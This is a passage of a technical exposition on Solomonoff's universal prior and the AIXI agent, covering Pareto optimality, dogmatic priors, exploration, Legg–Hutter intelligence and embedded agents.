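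This is an advantage over the rule 1/(i(i + 1)). Suppose we renumber the list so that hypothesis 2^m moves to position 2m, for every m, and the other hypotheses fill the remaining places. This renumbering is simple, but under that rule it enormously raises the weight of the moved hypothesis when m is large.

But invariance doesn't determine how fast the weights should fall as K grows either. The weights 2^(−2K(ν)) also change by at most a constant factor when we rename the hypotheses. They pass the grouping test too, since a sum of squares of positive numbers is never more than the square of their sum. Invariance is a reason to use weights that depend on K, but only the comparison of bounds is a reason to choose 2^(−K) among them.

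Hutter's treatment of background knowledge helps answer the rival that favours λ. Let y be everything the forecaster already knows, and let K(ν | y) be the length of the shortest program for ν on a machine that can also read y. Hutter proposes 2^(−K(ν | y)) as the weights for someone with that knowledge. If y contains evidence for λ, perhaps because it includes most of λ's description, then K(λ | y) is small and λ gets a large weight. Irrelevant knowledge does almost no harm, since K(ν | y) exceeds K(ν) by at most a constant. On this view, a forecaster with good reasons to favour λ can include them in y. Without such reasons, the forecaster has arbitrarily picked one of about 2^1000 equally complicated hypotheses.

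### Deriving the prior from indifference

Hutter sketches another way to derive the universal prior, in which the preference for short programs is a result rather than a premise. He treats all 2^l inputs of length l for the reference machine as equally likely and counts those that make the machine's output begin with x. As l grows, their share approaches M_U(x). For the toy machine with three instructions, five of the eight inputs of length 3 give an output that begins with 1 (000, 001, 010, 011 and 101). The share is 5/8, which equals the M(1) = 0.625 calculated earlier. Short programs count for more because they have more continuations of a given length. The one-bit program 0, for example, accounts for four of the five inputs.

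The no-free-lunch theorems apply indifference to the data, whereas Solomonoff's prior applies it to the machine's input. The machine then turns evenly distributed inputs into very unevenly distributed outputs.

Peter Sunehag and Hutter turned this idea into an axiomatic derivation in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011). They start from four demands on an agent's behaviour, which they call rationality, computability, indifference and time consistency. Rationality concerns which bets the agent accepts. If its choices among bets are coherent, it must value them as if it had probabilities. Time consistency links its later choices to its earlier ones. These two demands belong to ordinary Bayesian theory, and any Bayes mixture can meet them. The features specific to Solomonoff's prior come from computability, which brings in a universal machine, and indifference, which requires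 treating the machine's inputs evenly.

The axioms make the assumptions easier to see, but someone who doubts Occam's razor can doubt indifference for the same reasons. It is not obvious why one should be indifferent between a machine's inputs rather than its outputs, or between this machine's inputs rather than another's. Sterkenburg's result about replacing the coin flips further weakens the case for indifference, since an uneven distribution over inputs leads to the same class of priors.

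### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Some researchers see a similar bias in neural networks. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which of the 2^128 yes-or-no functions of seven bits it computed. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), with the uncomputable K replaced by a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. The number of functions doubles with each bit of complexity, which roughly cancels this fall. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the parameters from a wider distribution, networks trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs made many more errors on the rest if the target function was simple. The journal version, published in 2025, notes a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction and suggests exploring the connection.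 Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but sees little use or even meaning in treating this bias as a stand-in for a universal one. Because the network is computable, its bias must suit some data and not others, and he regards the match with one family of compression algorithms as only a starting point for finding out which data it suits.

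## Using the prior in an acting agent: AIXI

In sequence prediction, forecasts don't affect the data. AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, uses a universal mixture to choose actions that do affect what comes next. A poor reference machine adds at most a fixed amount to a predictor's total loss, but no such bound holds for AIXI.

### Environments, policies and values

The agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment answers with a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule that picks an action after every possible history of actions and percepts. An environment ν gives probabilities to the percepts for any given actions, written

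ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t).

The double bar indicates that ν assigns no probabilities to the actions. A percept may depend on all the agent's actions so far, but not on later ones.

For AIXI, the class of hypotheses contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. As with sequences, some of these environments may stop producing percepts. The universal mixture is again a weighted sum,

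ξ(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t),

and a universal machine defines such a mixture if it reads the agent's actions along with its coin flips. Bayes' rule updates the weights after each percept.

The discount γ_t is the weight given to the reward at step t, and the discounts have a finite sum. The value V_ν(π) of a policy π in an environment ν is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, divided by the sum of the discounts, so it lies between 0 and 1. AIXI is a policy π that maximizes V_ξ(π), the value under the mixture ξ. Any rule can break ties between equally good actions.

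An example shows how such an agent weighs information against reward. The agent can pull one of two levers at each step. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and the agent assigns the first possibility a weight of 0.2. The discounts on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Policy | Value if right pays 1 | Value if right pays 0 | Value under the mixture |
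|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right once, then the better lever | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The best policy under the mixture is to pull the left lever forever. Trying the right lever once is worth 0.25 + 0.75w, where w is the weight on the right lever paying 1, so the agent should try it only if w is above 1/3. The agent learns nothing about the right lever by pulling the left one, so w stays at 0.2 and the agent never tries the right lever.

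### Hutter's theorems of 2002

The value is linear in the environment, which means that V_ξ(π) is the weighted average of the values V_ν(π). In 2002, Hutter used this to prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, by the same argument as for predictors. AIXI is also balanced Pareto optimal, since

Σ w(ν) · [V_ν(AIXI) − V_ν(π)] ≥ 0 for every policy π.

In the lever example, "always right" is not Pareto optimal, because "right once, then the better lever" does as well in one environment and better in the other. The other two policies are both Pareto optimal, and the choice between them depends on the weights.

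Hutter also asked when AIXI's value approaches that of an agent that knows the true environment. Suppose some policy's value falls short of the best possible by at most Δ in every environment of the class. AIXI's average shortfall, weighted by w, can't exceed this policy's, so it is also at most Δ. No shortfall is negative, so AIXI's shortfall in the true environment μ is at most Δ/w(μ). Therefore, if any policy learns to act optimally throughout a class, the mixture's best policy does too, a property Hutter calls self-optimizing.

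If the agent looks further ahead as time passes, self-optimizing policies exist for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state again and again. Discounts of 1/t² make the agent look further ahead, but discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do not. In the lever example, an agent with discounts of 1/t² pulls left six times and then tries the right lever, because by then a single lost reward is small compared with the possible gain over all the remaining steps.

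The class of all computable environments has no self-optimizing policy. Suppose that in one environment, pulling the left lever first brings reward 1 forever and pulling the right lever first brings reward 0 forever. In another, the rewards are reversed. No policy can do well in both, because the first pull fixes all later rewards before the policy can learn which environment it is in.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

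Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that, over the computable environments, Pareto optimality excludes no policy at all. Their proof starts from an arbitrary policy π and supposes that a rival beats it:

1. The rival does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must therefore choose different actions after some history h that both can reach, at a time when later rewards still count.
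2. Let μ be the environment that produces the percepts in h whatever the agent does. If the agent's next action is the one π chooses after h, μ gives reward 1 forever. After any other action, it gives reward 0 forever.
3. In μ, both policies earn the same rewards up to the end of h. After that, π earns 1 at every step and the rival earns 0. The rival does worse in μ, which contradicts step 1.

A program for μ needs only a finite list of percepts and one action, so μ is computable even if π is not. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", because each policy has some that favour it. In the lever example, "right once, then the better lever" no longer beats "always right" once the class includes an environment in which the right lever gives reward 0 on the first pull but a second pull brings reward 1 forever. A rival that gives up only after two failures still beats "always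 right" until the class also includes an environment in which the reward starts at the third pull. The computable environments include such an environment for every rival of this kind.

The proof works because an environment can react to what the agent does. In sequence prediction, the data source cannot reward one forecaster and punish another for the same forecast. An agent's policy is Pareto optimal even if it does nothing, or is designed to earn as little reward as possible under ξ.

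### The indifference prior

Balanced Pareto optimality still distinguishes between policies, but it depends on the weights and therefore on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct two kinds of machine that make AIXI behave badly.

The indifference prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps, after which rewards no longer count. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary universal machine. A new machine first reads m random bits, one for each step of the agent's life. It then runs U on the rest of its input, but swaps the two actions at every step whose random bit is 1.

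Under this machine's prior, each action is as likely to have the effects of 0 as those of 1. An agent may work out afterwards whether the machine swapped the actions at a given step, but it can't use this to predict the next swap, because each step has its own random bit. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, so they are all optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

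Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits. It needs an m-bit compiler to run U, so an agent that lives for a million steps would need a machine with a million-bit compiler. With a compiler that long, a predictor has no useful guarantee for the first million symbols either.

### The dogmatic prior

The other construction needs only a short compiler. Take any computable policy π, such as "always left", and any universal mixture ξ from a machine U. Define an environment ν as follows:

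- As long as the agent acts as π would, ν gives percepts the same probabilities as ξ.
- From the first action that differs from π's, ν gives reward 0 forever.

Now let a new machine read ten bits. If they are all 0, it runs U on the rest of the input, and otherwise it produces percepts according to ν. Its prior is

ξ′ = (1/1024) · ξ + (1023/1024) · ν.

While the agent follows π, both parts of ξ′ predict every percept equally well, so their weights never change. The agent assigns probability 1023/1024 to receiving reward 0 forever if it takes a different action. Even if the remaining 1/1024 brought the maximum reward at every step, that action would be worth at most 1/1024. Following π is worth V_ξ(π), calculated from the current history. AIXI therefore keeps following π as long as this value exceeds 1/1024.

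Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior and prove the result for any threshold ε above zero, using slightly different weights. In their table of compiler lengths, the compiler for running the good machine on the bad one is −log₂ ε bits long, rounded up, which is 10 bits for ε = 1/1024. The compiler for running the bad machine on the good one requires programs for U, π and ε, plus a constant number of bits. This compiler need not be long if π is simple, so a rule that accepts only machines with short compilers in both directions may accept a dogmatic machine.

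It matters that ν copies ξ. In the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a commenter objects to a cruder version of the prior because the agent would soon notice that it was not receiving the rewards the prior predicted. The commenter's example, an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid", avoids this problem because the threatening environment matches ordinary experience until the agent disobeys.

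A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform very badly even in simple tasks. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With a prior dogmatic about π, AIXI also gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because once it knows that π's next guess is wrong, it expects almost no reward from following π at that step and so expects to lose little by deviating.

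If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. Without this restriction, for every computable policy and any chosen margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value is within that margin of the policy's value in every environment.

### Why prediction survives a bad machine

A ten-bit compiler increases a forecaster's total logarithmic loss by at most 10 points. The forecaster sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so a false hypothesis that affects its predictions loses weight when they fail. An agent sees only what follows the actions it takes. The dogmatic prior is false about the actions the agent doesn't take, so no percept it receives while following π is evidence against the false part.

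Dominance still holds for the mixture over environments, and it still makes predictions converge along the path the agent takes, which is called on-policy convergence. If the agent follows π in the true environment μ, the difference between V_ξ(π) and V_μ(π), calculated from the current history, tends to zero with probability 1. The theorem does not cover policies the agent isn't following. In the first lever example, the agent correctly expects 0.5 at every step, but after a million pulls of the left lever it still assigns only a 20% probability to the right one being better.

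Looking further ahead solved the lever problem because the agent lost only one reward if a try failed. It does not help against a dogmatic prior, under which the agent will probably lose all future rewards after a single disobedient action.

### Adding exploration

AIXI may never gather the data that would correct its prior, and one remedy is to make it explore more than is optimal under that prior. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the best possible value, averaged over the steps so far, tends to zero in every environment of the class. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI lacks this property. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds periods of exploration to AIXI's usual behaviour, which makes it weakly asymptotically optimal for any reference machine.

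Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself to tend to zero, and no deterministic agent achieves this over all computable environments. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes an agent called Inq that achieves it by acting partly at random. Another remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks one environment at random according to the current weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one. The expected shortfall of this agent tends to zero.

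These guarantees do not depend on the machine, but they are weaker than they sound. The shortfall compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. In a trap where every action brings reward 0, every policy is optimal, so the shortfall is zero. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. According to Catt, any asymptotically optimal agent is eventually incapacitated.

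Catt's thesis therefore describes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a human mentor and asks for help less often over time. Mentee is not asymptotically optimal, but in small simulated grids with traps it did better than agents that are. The thesis also suggests giving AIXI a "good" initial history. Both proposals rely on someone's knowledge of which actions are safe or worth trying, which comes from outside the universal prior.

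Researchers still use AIXI as an ideal. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". The version of the textbook's first chapter adapted for Catt's thesis says that AIXI eventually acts as well as the optimal agent for any environment in its class, but later reports Orseau's proof to the contrary. It also notes that AIXI's optimality properties are either trivial or highly dependent on the prior. Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI may serve as a gold standard, but conclude that it is a relative theory, because each reference machine gives a different standard.

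### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by how well it achieves goals in a wide range of environments. They weight the environments by the universal prior, so the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V_ν(π) = V_ξ(π).

AIXI has the highest score on the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure by definition, provided that it uses the same prior as the measure. An agent has the highest score exactly when it is balanced Pareto optimal, so the measure depends on the reference machine just as much as balanced Pareto optimality does.

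Leike and Hutter show this by changing either the agent's machine or the measure's. If the measure stays fixed, they choose a policy that scores close to the minimum and give AIXI a prior that is dogmatic about that policy, so AIXI also scores close to the minimum.

One can instead keep AIXI fixed and choose a measure under which it scores badly. Let a be AIXI's first action, and let ν be an environment in which starting with a gives reward 0 forever and starting with any other action gives reward 1 forever. The mixture 0.999 · ν + 0.001 · ξ is universal. Under this mixture, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Similarly, any computable policy, including one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the maximum score under some universal prior.

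A policy can also score highly without a general ability to learn. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, rewards after the first ten steps carry less than a thousandth of the total weight. A policy that looks up AIXI's first ten actions in a table covering every possible history therefore scores within 0.001 of AIXI. The table is finite, so the policy is computable, but this does not provide a way to find the right entries.

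Calculating actual intelligence scores requires choosing a reference machine. Catt reports that Legg and Joel Veness used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to estimate the intelligence of several agents in 2011, so their scores are relative to that language.

### Missing probability as death or ignorance

A universal mixture over environments also loses probability, because some programs stop producing percepts. This was mainly a technical problem for a predictor, but an agent's value depends on how we interpret the loss. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets it as the agent's estimate of its probability of dying. A history that ends brings no further rewards, so under the usual definition of value, death is equivalent to receiving reward 0 forever.

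This makes the choice of zero point important. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, would not change the preferences of an agent that could not die. But death still counts as 0, which is now the best possible reward, and Martin and colleagues found that agents with only negative rewards seek death.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, a program that stops has failed to predict, and the history may continue in any way. They consider every probability measure that distributes the missing probability among the possible continuations, and calculate the agent's expected reward under the worst of them.

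If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so both interpretations give the same value. Otherwise they can differ. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, the agent can take action 1 for a reward of 1, or action 2 for a reward of 2, but action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discounts are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

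| Policy | Value if ending means death | Value if ending means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The figure of 4/3 comes from giving the agent the lowest possible reward, 1, at every step after the percepts end. The agent should avoid action 2 under the first interpretation and choose it under the second, so the machine and the weights alone do not determine the agent's behaviour.

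Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. But they say that treating it as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to normalise the prior instead.

### Agents that are part of their environment

AIXI treats its own policy as outside the world, which limits what its prior can cover. The prior includes only lower semicomputable environments, and AIXI is not lower semicomputable. An environment that contains another AIXI may therefore lie outside the hypothesis class, in which case the mixture need not dominate it and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

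An alternative is to treat actions and percepts as a single sequence and apply Solomonoff's original prior to it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study this agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The weight of each hypothesis depends on how well it predicts both the agent's actions and its percepts, so a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the actions well even if it predicts the percepts badly.

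Wyeth and Hutter use an environment in which each percept repeats the agent's last action. AIXI's mixture gives the correct percepts a total probability that never falls below the weight of this environment. Under the joint prior, that probability falls to zero for some sequences of actions. The proof uses the earlier result that the plain universal prior can fail to learn copied bits when the other bits are arbitrary. As in that case, normalising the prior helps, and joint AIXI then learns every deterministic computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make the probability fall to zero.

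*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* puts the prior on whole universes that include the agent. Reflective oracles let the class of hypotheses include universes that contain other agents of the same kind. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so it gets a larger weight. The agent's own choice therefore becomes evidence about what similar agents will do.

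The embedded prior can change what an agent should do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's will defect. An agent with the embedded prior can expect its copy to make the same choice, so it has a reason to cooperate. How strong that reason is depends on how much shorter the description of two similar agents is than that of two different ones, which again depends on the reference machine.
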